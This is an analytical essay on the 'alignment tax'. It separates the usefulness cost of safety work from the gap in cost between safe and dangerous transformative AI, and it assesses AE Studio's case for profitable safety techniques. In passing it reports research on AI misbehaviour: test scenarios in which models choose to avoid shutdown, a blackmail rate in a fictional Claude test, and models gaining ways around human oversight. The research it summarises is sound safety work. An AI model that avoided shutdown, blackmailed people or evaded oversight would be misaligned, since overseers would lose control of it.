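# Why cheap or profitable safety techniques may not reduce the cost of building safe AI

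## What the cost of safe AI means, and two costs that are confused

AI safety researchers usually call the cost of making AI safe the "alignment tax" or "safety tax", meaning whatever extra a developer must spend or give up to have a safe system instead of an unsafe one. The phrase covers several quantities, two of which are easy to confuse. The usefulness cost is how much safety work reduces a system's usefulness, and it is negative when the work makes the system more useful. The gap is how much more it costs to build a safe system than a dangerous one, at a level of power that no system has yet reached. Safety work may change the gap too, but a technique can have no usefulness cost, or even make a product sell better, and still leave the gap unchanged or widen it.

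The level of power in question is that of transformative AI, which Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people, and adds that no such transformation has happened yet.

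The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The intentions may be those of a developer, a user, a community or society as a whole. Safety is a wider aim than alignment, because a model that does what a criminal asks is aligned with the criminal but still unsafe.

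Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard alignment technique. People rate a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model towards outputs that people rate highly. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading labs use RLHF, and it is appealing because it can be used for goals that nobody can write down exactly. For example, "helpful" is hard to define formally, but a person can still rate how helpful an answer is.

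Monitoring means checking what a model does or writes while it works. A person or another model can do the checking. For example, a second model might read each command an AI agent issues and hold back suspicious ones for a human to review.

Bengio and colleagues use "control" broadly, to mean the ability to influence what a system does, including the ability to halt it. In much safety research it means, more narrowly, measures meant to prevent harm even if the model is not aligned, such as monitoring the model or withholding internet access or permission to change files.

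### Where the phrase "alignment tax" comes from

Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had published a page in 2017 on the extra development time an aligned AI project would need. Christiano's talk made the phrase popular. He described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and having one that is competent, and called the tax the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

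The talk came with a diagram of the whole problem of making AI go well, which Christiano posted that October as *AI alignment landscape* (2019). The diagram has separate branches for making AI aligned, making AI competent and coping with AI's effects on the world. Rohin Shah summarised it for a newsletter on alignment research. He noted that the tax applies only to the alignment branch, and described the tax as extra technical cost for safety.

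Christiano saw two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to pay it, meaning that companies and governments can accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. *Alignment tax*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, divides the work of getting the tax paid into persuading individual actors to pay and helping groups coordinate so that they pay together. This work is meant to increase a developer's safety budget, which is the amount of usefulness the developer is willing to give up for safety.

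The other response is to reduce the tax. Researchers can speed up the development of algorithms that are easy to align, so that these catch up with algorithms that are harder to align, or they can find ways to align the algorithms developers already use. Either approach succeeds if the aligned version of an algorithm costs so little extra that developers choose it within their existing budgets.

The definition most people now meet is in LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum where much of the discussion of AI alignment has taken place. It defines the tax as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. The entry warns that "tax" can mislead, since the cost may be developer time, computing power or lower performance as well as money. It describes two extremes. With "No Tax", aligning the system loses no performance, so nobody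 has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With "Max Tax", aligning the system loses all performance, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and no benefit from AI at all. The entry places the likely case somewhere between the two.

The definition in this account compares the cost of building two systems, but the extremes compare how well the systems perform once both are built. Suppose an aligned system would perform exactly as well as its unaligned rival, but finding out how to align it would take ten years of research. The tax is then zero when measured by performance and ten years when measured by the cost of building. A developer in a hurry would have a strong reason to deploy the unaligned system, because the aligned one would not exist yet.

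### Performance, development and time to deployment

Jan Leike, then leading a safety team at OpenAI, separated some of these costs in an essay from around the start of 2023, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is the performance a model loses through alignment, relative to an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning a model, including researchers' time, computing power, and payment to the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model, which has learned from a large body of text but has had no further training, and having a sufficiently aligned version of it. Leike cares about all three because they affect adoption. They hurt even a company without competitors, because customers value a weaker model less, high development costs discourage investment, and each day of delay means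 lost sales.

Developers usually measured the performance tax as the points a model lost on standard benchmarks after alignment training. This was sometimes negative, meaning the model had improved. Benchmarks also don't measure all of the tax. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that made some legitimate uses harder, and Leike counts this as a performance tax even if no benchmark score changed.

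Leike proposed a more natural unit, the extra computing power needed to recover the lost performance. Developers can often raise a model's performance by using more computing power at inference, when a trained model produces its answers. If the unaligned model reaches performance Z on some capability, and the aligned model needs T% more computing power to rise from a lower performance Z′ to Z, the tax on that capability is T%. A simple way to use the extra power is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the best one. If the aligned model reaches Z when the developer always takes the best of 2 answers, the computing power doubles and the tax is 100%.

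Leike's other example contains a small error. If a developer needs the best of 4 answers on 10% of tasks and a single answer on the rest, Leike multiplies 4 by 10% and reports a tax of 40%. But the total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original computing power, so the tax is 30%. The 40% figure includes the single answer that the unaligned model would also have needed on each harder task. Calculated the same way, the tax in the best-of-2 case would be 200%. Elsewhere in the essay, Leike counts only the extra. If alignment work would cost 1% of a new system's development before tax, a 1,000% tax raises that to 11%, the original 1% plus ten times as much again.

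The conversion is useful because it puts a price on lost quality, but it works only where more computing power restores the performance. A model that refuses a legitimate request will often refuse it in all four of its attempts, and then no finite T brings it back to Z.

Leike gave a rough guess of the development tax from experience. InstructGPT, the version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow instructions, had cost perhaps 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, so the same work on a model ten times larger would have taken a similar effort. Leike thought spending on alignment would probably grow anyway in practice, because a more expensive model justifies a larger team.

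Time to deployment had been falling. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, from collecting prompts and example answers to human evaluation of the finished model. By the time of the essay, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse much of its code and data. Leike did not expect this speedup to last, because at some point more capable models will take on tasks too hard for human raters to judge. The same techniques will then no longer be able to align them, and developers will need AI systems to help with the rating. The infrastructure for doing that well was still under development, so speeding up the existing procedure would not shorten the wait for an aligned version of a much stronger model.

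In a remark about how to count costs, the same essay comes close to distinguishing the usefulness cost from the gap. If there is a solution to the alignment problem that works at any level of capability, the cost of finding it is part of the development tax on artificial general intelligence (AI that equals people at nearly all cognitive tasks). Leike would not count that cost toward today's models, because they do not need the solution. A company can therefore keep all three taxes on its current models low while the largest part of the cost of a safe, far more powerful system is still to come.

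### What later work measures under the same name

Later papers have kept the phrase and measured different things with it. The plainest formula is in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), which defines the alignment tax as

Δ = Φ(pretrained model) − Φ(model after safety training),

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests. A model that scores 80 before safety training and 77 after it has paid a tax of 3 points. This is a usefulness cost, and everything in the formula can be read off two models that already exist.

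*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures the safety tax by both the loss of general capabilities and the complexity of implementing a technique. It proposes inserting synthetic texts into the data a model first learns from. This would require no new algorithm or architecture, and its effect on general capabilities appears marginal. Both points count in the proposal's favour because, as Leike argues, developers are more likely to adopt a technique when its tax is low.

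*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence, in which the tax is the computing power and time that safety takes, slowing development. This tax has little to do with how useful the system is to customers. A racer that accepts it improves the chance that the finished system yields its prize instead of a catastrophe, but risks letting the rival get there first. If a laboratory's safety training improves every benchmark but takes six months, the tax is zero under the formula in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* but heavy in the race model.

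*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models for safety, found the same variety among experiments alone. The studies it groups as work on an alignment or safety tax measure different aspects of the trade-off. The survey recommends measuring safety, fit with people's preferences and task performance together, without assuming that safety must reduce usefulness. This is sound advice for measuring the usefulness cost, but even complete measurements of this kind can't show how far we are from a system that nobody has built.

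### Three quantities

A comment on LessWrong in 2024 drew the distinction most clearly. The commenter was replying to *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post which argued that some safety techniques make AI systems more capable, and listed three things that people might be lumping together as "alignment tax". In the terms introduced above, with one addition, they are:

- The gap: the cost of building the nearest safe transformative system, minus the cost of building the nearest dangerous one. "Nearest" means closest to existing technology.
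- The expected gap: the expected cost of the transformative AI that developers are likely to build, given that it is safe, minus the expected cost of the transformative AI they are likely to build whether or not it is safe.
- The average usefulness cost: how much, on average, effort spent on alignment takes away from the capability or usefulness of AI.

The commenter argued that the usefulness cost can be negative while the gap and the expected gap are both positive. Alignment work may improve AI products and still leave safe transformative AI harder to build than the dangerous kind. The commenter wrote that it is "way too hasty" to call such a situation optimistic. The commenter also described the same facts more gloomily as "unavoidable dual use research", meaning research that is a step towards both safe and dangerous systems, because the people who make AI safer cannot help making it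 more powerful as well.

Anyone with access to a model before and after safety training can estimate the usefulness cost now. But the gap is the difference between two costs that nobody has yet incurred, so evidence about it has to be indirect. It must come from judgements about what each kind of system will require and which of those requirements a given piece of research supplies. This difference in evidence may be one reason why arguments so often use the usefulness cost in place of the gap.

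### Average and marginal usefulness cost

The commenter defined the usefulness cost as an average over alignment effort. A developer deciding whether to add one more safety measure needs to know the marginal cost, which is how much usefulness that measure would take away from a system that already has all the others. The average and marginal costs can have opposite signs.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer has applied five safety techniques. One, a form of training on human feedback, raised the product's usefulness by 12 points, and the other four each lowered it by 2. Together they raised usefulness by 4 points, so the average usefulness cost is −0.8 points per technique, and the developer can truthfully report that safety work has made the product more useful overall. But if a sixth technique resembles the last four, its marginal cost is +2. The negative average is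 no reason to expect the next technique to have no usefulness cost, and a rival who skips that technique will have the more useful product.

The average cost can also be higher than the marginal cost. A developer's first safety measure may be expensive because it requires new infrastructure, such as a system for recording everything the company's AI agents do, while later measures that use the same records may cost almost nothing. A developer who judged the next measure by the average cost would wrongly turn it down.

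Another commenter under *The case for a negative alignment tax* preferred to leave profitable techniques out of the sum. If 90% of alignment methods increased capabilities cost-effectively and 10% did not, this commenter would still count the 10% as a tax. In the example above, that gives a tax of 8 points, while the plain sum gives a gain of 4. Counting this way makes sense for some purposes. Developers will adopt the profitable methods even if they don't care about safety, so persuasion, regulation and safety budgets matter only for the rest.

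The same commenter asked what else the money could have bought. Suppose a sum spent on safety adds 3 points of usefulness, and the same sum spent directly on capabilities would have added 5. The usefulness cost of the safety work is then −3 compared with doing nothing but +2 compared with the best alternative, so a company that cares only about its product will spend the money on capabilities.

The measured cost of RLHF similarly depends on the baseline. The natural baseline is the pretrained model, which is awkward to use because it hasn't been trained to answer requests. A stricter baseline is a model trained the same way but with raters who reward only helpfulness. One reply to the post argued that dropping the preference for harmless answers would probably not hurt capabilities and might well help them. That would make the cost of the safety part positive even where the cost of RLHF as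 a whole is negative.

### The gap as a formula

The gap needs only one line of algebra. Write c(safe) for the cost of building the nearest safe transformative system and c(dangerous) for the cost of building the nearest dangerous one. Then

G = c(safe) − c(dangerous).

Suppose that a new technique lowers c(safe) by an amount a and lowers c(dangerous) by an amount b. The new gap is

G′ = (c(safe) − a) − (c(dangerous) − b) = G − (a − b).

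So the technique narrows the gap if a is greater than b, leaves it unchanged if the two are equal, and widens it if b is greater. This condition does not include the technique's effect on the usefulness of today's products. A technique that makes AI more useful therefore makes safe AI easier to build relative to dangerous AI only if a is greater than b, and the technique's profitability does not show that a is greater.

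The following figures and the techniques in the table are invented for illustration. Suppose the nearest safe system takes 100 units of effort to build and the nearest dangerous one takes 70, so the gap is 30. Each row of the table starts again from 100 and 70.

| Technique (invented) | Today's products become | a | b | New costs, safe and dangerous | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training that makes models follow instructions better | more useful | 10 | 10 | 90 and 60 | 30 |
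| Error-catching that lets AI agents run for weeks unattended | more useful | 5 | 20 | 95 and 50 | 45 |
| A test of what a model is aiming at, which also helps to debug it | more useful | 25 | 10 | 75 and 60 | 15 |
| A slow verification step, of no help to anyone who skips it | less useful | 25 | 0 | 75 and 70 | 5 |

Research on better instruction-following is purely dual-use. Every design needs it, so it brings both systems 10 units nearer and the gap between them stays at 30. Whether this is good or bad depends on factors outside the formula, such as whether the world would have made use of the lost time.

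The error-catching method might come from a safety team that sincerely wanted to stop agents from making harmful mistakes. It helps a careless developer most, because long unattended runs were the main thing its design lacked. A careful developer benefits less, because its design does not let agents run unattended for so long. The product improves and safe AI becomes somewhat cheaper in absolute terms, but the gap grows by half.

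The test of a model's aims improves the product and narrows the gap to 15. Enthusiasts for profitable safety work have this case in mind, and it is consistent with the algebra. But the verification step narrows the gap most, to 5, and it makes today's products worse. A company or funder that ranked these four techniques by their effect on usefulness would put it last.

A safe system that performs badly has further to go before it is transformative, and a already accounts for this loss of usefulness. The cost c(safe) is the cost of a system that is both safe and transformative, so if verification slows that system down, c(safe) includes the cost of restoring its performance, perhaps with extra computing power as in Leike's conversion. The figure of 25 is the saving left after that cost is subtracted. A loss of usefulness in this year's products may come from features that the transformative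 system will not share, so it affects the gap only to the extent that it changes a or b.

Each cost in the formula is the lowest in its class, so a technique changes c(safe) only if it makes some safe design cheaper than the cheapest safe design was before. If the cheapest safe design costs 100 and another costs 130, a technique that saves 20 on the more expensive one brings it to 110 and leaves c(safe) at 100. Another saving of 20 would bring it to 90 and narrow the gap by 10. Research on a much more expensive design can therefore look worthless by this measure for a long time before it lowers c(safe).

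The gap G would be zero or negative if the cheapest way to build transformative AI happened to be safe. A developer would then have to make a special effort to build a dangerous system. People usually expect G to be positive, because a safe system has to meet a requirement that a dangerous one doesn't have to meet.

The two costs can also be compared as a ratio. At 100 and 70, the safe system costs about 43% more than the dangerous one. After the dual-use technique the costs are 90 and 60, so the difference is still 30, but the safe system now costs 50% more. With cuts of 12 and 10, the difference falls to 28 while the premium rises to about 47%. A development that halves both costs, such as much cheaper chips, takes them to 50 and 35, which reduces the difference to 15 and leaves the premium at 43%. Which comparison matters depends on the kind of cost. For time, the difference is the natural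 one, since it is the number of months for which only the dangerous system is within reach. For money, a developer who allots a fixed percentage to safety will look at the ratio. The condition that a must exceed b is a condition on the difference.

### How the expected gap can move on its own

The gap compares two systems that developers could build. The expected gap accounts for what they are likely to build, so it depends on people's choices as well as technology.

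In the simplest case there are only the two designs from the example, at 100 and 70, and p is the chance that developers build the safe one. Given that the system is safe, its cost is 100. The expected cost without that condition is 100p + 70(1 − p). Subtracting, the expected gap comes to 30(1 − p), or in general

expected gap = (1 − p) × G.

If p is 0.2, the expected cost of whatever developers build is 76, and the expected gap is 24. If p rises to 0.6, perhaps because a government imposes liability for accidents or the leading companies reach an agreement, the expected cost becomes 88 and the expected gap falls to 12. This happens without any new discovery, and the safe system still costs 100, the dangerous one still costs 70, and G is still 30. These numbers, again, are only an illustration.

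Christiano's two responses to the alignment tax correspond to the two factors in this product. Work that makes developers willing to pay the tax raises p, and work that makes the safe design relatively cheaper lowers G. Either reduces the expected gap, so we can't tell from a fall in the expected gap whether anyone has made technical progress.

The two factors can also have opposite effects. The error-catching method from the table widens the gap from 30 to 45. If the companies using it also become so much more comfortable with safety work that p rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the expected gap improves from 24 to 0.4 × 45 = 18, even though the gap itself has become worse.

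The simple product no longer holds when there are more than two designs, because developers may not choose the cheapest design of either kind. For example, a safe system might be available at 100, but those who build safely might prefer an especially cautious one that costs 120. If p is 0.2, the expected cost of whatever developers build is then 80 and the expected gap is 40, although G is still 30.

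When p is 1, the expected gap in the two-design case is zero whatever the value of G. Every developer builds the safe system and pays the extra 30, though any one of them could still save that 30 by building the dangerous system instead.

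## The view that profitable safety work brings safe AI closer

The optimistic view of profitable safety work starts from commercial pressure. AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research programme, set out this view in 2024. Its paper *The case for a negative alignment tax* describes a "trillion dollar attractor state towards ever-more-powerful AI". It argues that companies will keep building more capable systems whatever safety researchers prefer, so a plan that needs them to stop is unrealistic, and a plan that ignores the danger could be suicidal. AE Studio therefore wants safe AI to be what companies would build for their own reasons.

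On this view, a safety technique that also makes AI more capable is better than one that makes it equally safe but no more capable. AE Studio sees the extra capability as the reason developers would use the technique, though many safety researchers would count it as a drawback. A developer has no reason to refuse a technique that has no downside, but no strong reason to adopt it either. If the technique improves the product, any developer who goes without it falls behind. The best technique imaginable would be certain to remove the existential risk from AI, and would improve capabilities so much that nobody could compete without it.

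Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that makes its models more honest and also better at long tasks. Customers prefer these models, so rivals copy the method even if they have no interest in honesty. Each company then builds its next models with the data, code and experience it already has, so leaving the method out would mean extra work and a worse product. By the time transformative AI is within reach, the method is a standard part of building AI. AE Studio's main precedent is RLHF, which all the major laboratories use because it makes better products, though its cost depends on what it is compared with.

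AE Studio accepts that a developer may still have to choose between slightly more performance and slightly more alignment, but says a good technique would offer more of both than was available before. The post also warns against presenting capability gains as safety work when they have no real safety benefit.

### What alignment researchers think

The post opens with a survey of over a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed, somewhat or strongly, that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities. About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be much more hostile to capabilities work than the survey found.

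For the alignment survey reported in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, AE Studio recruited about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. It gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale. About 18% were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation, but about 60% had been in the field for less than two years.

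A survey like this can show what its respondents believe, and that a supposed taboo was weaker than they thought, but not that they are right. The questions also don't cover the gap between safe and dangerous AI. A researcher can believe that the two goals are compatible and also that a technique will bring both safe and dangerous AI closer by the same amount.

AE Studio originally took the result to mean that capabilities research is moving so fast that alignment research is unlikely to speed it up much. This is hard to reconcile with its later argument. If the respondents tolerate this work because it has little effect on capabilities, then the work differs from a technique that competitors must adopt, which needs to have a large effect. More than 60% of the respondents also supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so many of them had not given up on resisting the commercial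 pressure that AE Studio takes as given in its argument.

### Techniques that help safety and usefulness together

A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* objected that a technique can be profitable even when using it for safety is not. The commenter's example was a script that makes an AI agent think through the consequences of an action before taking it. A developer can have the agent check whether the action will work, what it will cost, whether it is ethical, or all of these. The script may well improve the product, but the ethics check, which is the part that makes it safer, adds a little time to the other checks.

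AE Studio accepted this and distinguished two kinds of technique. Some, like the script, can serve either alignment or capabilities, depending on how a developer implements them. Others improve both because the capability gain is integral to how they work. AE Studio supports both kinds, but its argument depends on the second. Competition makes companies copy whatever is profitable, so if they can take the profitable part of a technique and leave the safe part, only the profitable part is sure to spread.

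The candidate AE Studio is most excited about is what it calls prosocial algorithms, which are processes like those that let people feel empathy and understand other minds. If an AI system had the right ones, its goals would give weight to other agents' interests. AE Studio expects that such a system would not want to kill everyone. It also expects the system to be more capable, because people prefer to work with an AI they can trust and because many social skills may depend on these processes.

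Another commenter replied that an agent must be worse at achieving one goal if it also has to serve a second. In response, AE Studio proposed designing the agent so that other people's interests are part of its own goal from the start. This removes the conflict inside the agent, but it doesn't show that a rival agent without those concerns would be less capable. Understanding other minds is also useful to those who don't care about others, such as con artists. The benefits would be inseparable only if an AI needed concern for others in order to understand them well. AE Studio suspects this is the case but offers no experiment to support it.

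Process supervision has more evidence behind it. It rewards a model for each correct step of its reasoning, whereas outcome supervision rewards only a correct final answer. In 2023, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that this had a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain", and suggested that the gain could increase adoption. The method should help with safety because it trains the model to follow reasoning that people have approved, which is also easier to inspect. But a commenter on LessWrong's copy of the paper pointed out that the experiments measured capability and that the case for safety rested on an analogy.

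AE Studio considered OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in 2024, the strongest evidence so far that rewarding each reasoning step improves both alignment and capability. A commenter replied that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documents that it trained o1 this way. More than a year later, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Save the Good Prefix* that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relied on outcome rewards, and that the scores models give to individual steps are often noisy.

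So a technique that was shown to make a model more useful in 2023 had not become the standard method by the start of 2026, at least in published work. It did better than the alternative in OpenAI's original comparison, but a technique can do that without being necessary to compete. Developers compare it with everything else they could do, and rewarding final answers is simple and works well wherever a computer can check the answer.

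### The comparison with clean energy

AE Studio took the argument to policymakers in a 2025 follow-up, *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*. People dismissed clean power as an expensive luxury for decades, but solar and wind are now cheaper than fossil fuels in many places. The price of solar fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. The traditionally conservative city of Georgetown, Texas, moved to 100% renewable energy in 2015 because it expected lower and more stable costs. AE Studio thinks aligned AI could similarly become the competitive choice, and proposes that governments offer grants, computing credits and preferential contracts to companies that adopt the best alignment methods.

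The follow-up lists ten recent papers as examples of alignment that improves performance, but their relevance to safety varies a good deal. One describes a small model that corrects a larger model's answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest, which is a fair example. Another has a model generate, combine and refine candidate answers to planning problems. This raises its success rate, but it's hard to see why it counts as a safety technique. A third paper found that averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF preserves more of its original abilities. This reduces a positive alignment tax, so it is odd evidence for a negative one. One commenter worried that AI companies would collect subsidies for alignment by presenting capabilities work as safety work, and asked whether the government could tell the difference. The list suggests that telling them apart would be difficult.

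The energy comparison is also imperfect, because cheap clean power does not by itself retire coal plants. An electricity company that needs a new plant may choose solar, but an existing coal plant only has to cover its running costs to stay open, and it can generate at night. If demand is growing, new solar farms may add to the supply without replacing coal. Georgetown's decision did not require anyone to close a coal plant. Similarly, a profitable safe design could win most of the AI market while a few developers kept building dangerous systems.

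This matters more for AI than for energy. If clean power replaces 90% of coal, it removes about 90% of coal's emissions. But if 90% of developers build safe transformative AI, the remaining 10% might still cause a catastrophe.

The energy case is also easier because a better solar panel doesn't make coal cheaper to burn, so progress on solar lowers the relative cost of clean power. A new way of training AI may be just as useful to a careless developer as to a careful one, so it may not lower the relative cost of safe AI.

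The history of solar power also supports a different policy from the one AE Studio draws from it. Solar was very expensive at first and became cheap after decades of research, public support and growing production. A funder in the 1970s who backed only clean technologies that were already profitable would have turned it down. If AI safety is like solar power, there is a good case for investing in techniques that now make AI much less useful. AE Studio does say that early investment will reduce this loss of usefulness, but most of its argument concerns techniques that are profitable from the start.

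A second version of the essay, AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, uses the F-16 fighter jet as its comparison instead of solar power. Military leaders at first thought the F-16's lightweight design was impractical, but it outperformed heavier aircraft because it was more agile. The F-16 is a better example of inseparable benefits. It was agile partly because it was light, so a rival could not easily copy the agility without the lightness. The benefits of solar power are separable, since electricity is the same whether or not it is generated cleanly.

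### Alignment pretraining, a current low-cost technique

Another commenter in 2024 proposed creating large synthetic datasets that show good human values, or powerful AIs obeying people. Companies already wanted synthetic data to improve capabilities, so the commenter thought even selfish developers might accept this. *Alignment Pretraining* has since tested a version of the proposal. The idea is that a language model learns how AIs behave partly from what people write about them, and much of that writing describes AIs that deceive people or seize power, so adding texts about AIs that behave well might make the model behave better.

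The researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version used ordinary data, and another used data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two used the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic text, including invented news articles, research papers and stories. This text showed AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations for one version and badly for the other.

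The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a short scenario with an aligned and a misaligned option. The misaligned option was tempting because it would help with many goals, for instance by letting the AI avoid a shutdown. The synthetic texts covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers drew the other 1,503 from a textbook and wrote no synthetic texts about them, to see whether the effect would carry over. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned option before any further training.

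| Training data | Questions with related synthetic texts | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Texts about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Texts about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Much of the benefit survived the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. Adding the texts only in the last 1% of the initial training produced nearly as good an assistant as including them throughout, so a developer can apply the method to a model it already has.

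The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the texts were present throughout training, and to 47% when the researchers added them late. With the texts present throughout, scores on easy science questions and on physical common sense each fell by 11 points, but the score for following instructions did not change. The training runs were expensive, so the researchers did not repeat them to find out how much of this was chance. As measured, alignment pretraining makes a model slightly less useful, so it is not an example of a negative alignment tax, and competition alone would not force anyone to adopt it. The paper argues only that a low tax makes adoption more likely.

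Anthropic has adopted a related method. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training Claude models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants them to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In experiments, this reduced a model's rate of blackmail in a fictional test scenario from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Anthropic has used these techniques, with others, in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. A supporter celebrated this in *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, though a commenter there noted that Anthropic had not shown that the effect survives reinforcement learning for other goals, such as capabilities.

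This is good evidence that a company which cares about safety will adopt a cheap technique, but it is little evidence of what other companies will do. Anthropic was responding to misbehaviour it had found in its Claude 4 models, and Kutasov and colleagues do not suggest that customers demanded the change or that rivals will have to copy it.

The benefit may also be smaller in stronger models. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, on the data from *Alignment Pretraining*, and then trained it to reason, with no safety training. The texts had no significant effect on capabilities and still improved answers to the original multiple-choice questions, although by less than before. In more realistic conversations, texts about good AIs and texts about bad AIs produced similar improvements. In tests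 where the model acted as an agent, neither kind made a significant difference on average. The technique therefore left the model about as useful as before, but did little for safety in the settings that matter most. OpenAI tried only one set of texts and called the results preliminary.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training can undo the effect of midtraining. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both approaches gave the same answer. When the two approaches later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the second stage with 164 of the examples (2%)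 changed to favour the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still endorsed the charter about as often in conversation.

These results cast doubt on the idea that later systems will inherit safety from earlier techniques, although they come from an artificial task and laboratories may have better methods than the public ones Baines and colleagues used. Developers train their models heavily for commercial tasks, and a small amount of data that rewards the wrong motive could unintentionally remove the benefit.

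Alignment pretraining can also instil either good or bad values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of how the models should behave. They found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values if their specifications differed. *Alignment Pretraining* acknowledges that people with bad values could use such techniques to instil those values in models. Even if every developer adopted the technique, some might not use it for safety.

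### From what developers choose to the gap

AE Studio agreed with the commenter who distinguished the three quantities that improving capabilities through alignment research doesn't necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. It said it was specifically defending techniques that change "the strategic move for those who want to build maximally-capable AI". Developers would choose these techniques over others that offer similar capability gains without the safety.

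This is a claim about what developers will choose, so it concerns the expected gap. AE Studio argues that the right technique will raise p, the chance that developers build the safe system. But a technique can improve safety without making a system safe enough, so a developer who adopts it can still build a dangerous system. Even if every developer adopts the technique, p may not be close to 1.

Suppose a technique saves an amount s for anyone who builds transformative AI with it, and saves a developer who wants a safe system a further amount r in safety work. If dangerous systems can use the technique too, the cost of the nearest safe system falls by s + r and the cost of the nearest dangerous one falls by s, so the gap between them shrinks from G to G − r. The commercial benefit s gives developers a reason to adopt the technique, but it doesn't narrow the gap because it lowers both costs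 equally.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safe system costs 100, the dangerous one costs 70, and developers will pay at most 20 extra for safety. If a technique saves 15 on both systems (s = 15, r = 0), everyone adopts it and the costs fall to 85 and 55. The gap is still 30, so developers still build the dangerous system. If the technique also saves another 12 on the safe system alone (r = 12), the costs become 73 and 55, and developers are willing to pay the difference of 18.

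AE Studio's ideal technique does better because its benefits can't be separated from its safety. If any system that uses the technique is safe, nobody can use it to build a dangerous system, so the dangerous system still costs 70. With s at 15 and r at 12, the safe system costs 73, only 3 more. If s rises to 20, the safe system costs 68, and developers will build it even if they don't care about safety, because it is cheaper. Here commercial benefit narrows the gap, as AE Studio hopes.

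A profitable safety technique brings safe AI closer only if it keeps systems safe at the level of transformative AI and there is no way to get the same commercial benefit without the safety. None of the candidates so far has met both conditions. In a footnote to *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, AE Studio itself calls methods like its ten examples "highly unlikely to be sufficient for aligning superintelligent systems" and adds that greater capabilities can give models more ways to get around human oversight.

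## The view that profitable safety work can leave dangerous AI easier to build

Some AI safety researchers worry that their own work will speed up the development of the AI they are trying to prevent. This worry falls under differential technological development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2002. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, describes it as holding back dangerous technologies and accelerating those that improve safety. This advice is easy to follow when only careful people want a technology. Profitable safety techniques are harder to classify because careful and careless developers will both use them, and on the pessimistic view, the careless ones will often gain more.

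### The technology-tree game

In 2023 the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner compared research to a game in which players unlock technologies on a technology tree. A technology unlocks faster when the players already have more of the technologies it depends on. At the far end of the tree are several kinds of superintelligent AI, some safe and some dangerous. As soon as the players unlock any of these, the hastiest AI researchers start building it, so humanity wins if a safe kind is unlocked first.

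Reaching a safe outcome would be easy if every player were aiming for it, but the players have different motives. Some do pure research and want to unlock as much of the technology tree as possible. Others want a profitable technology of their own, and a reckless group heads for the nearest superintelligence, safe or not. Those who do want a safe outcome find it hard to coordinate. Steiner recommends that a strong player take the shortest path to a safe superintelligence that doesn't pass too close to a dangerous one. A weak player can't steer the whole field, so it should work out where the field is likely to end up and do research that will favour safe systems there.

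Steiner counts a technology as good if getting it for free would improve humanity's chances of winning, given what researchers have already unlocked and how all the players behave. A technology can therefore be good at one point in the game and bad at another.

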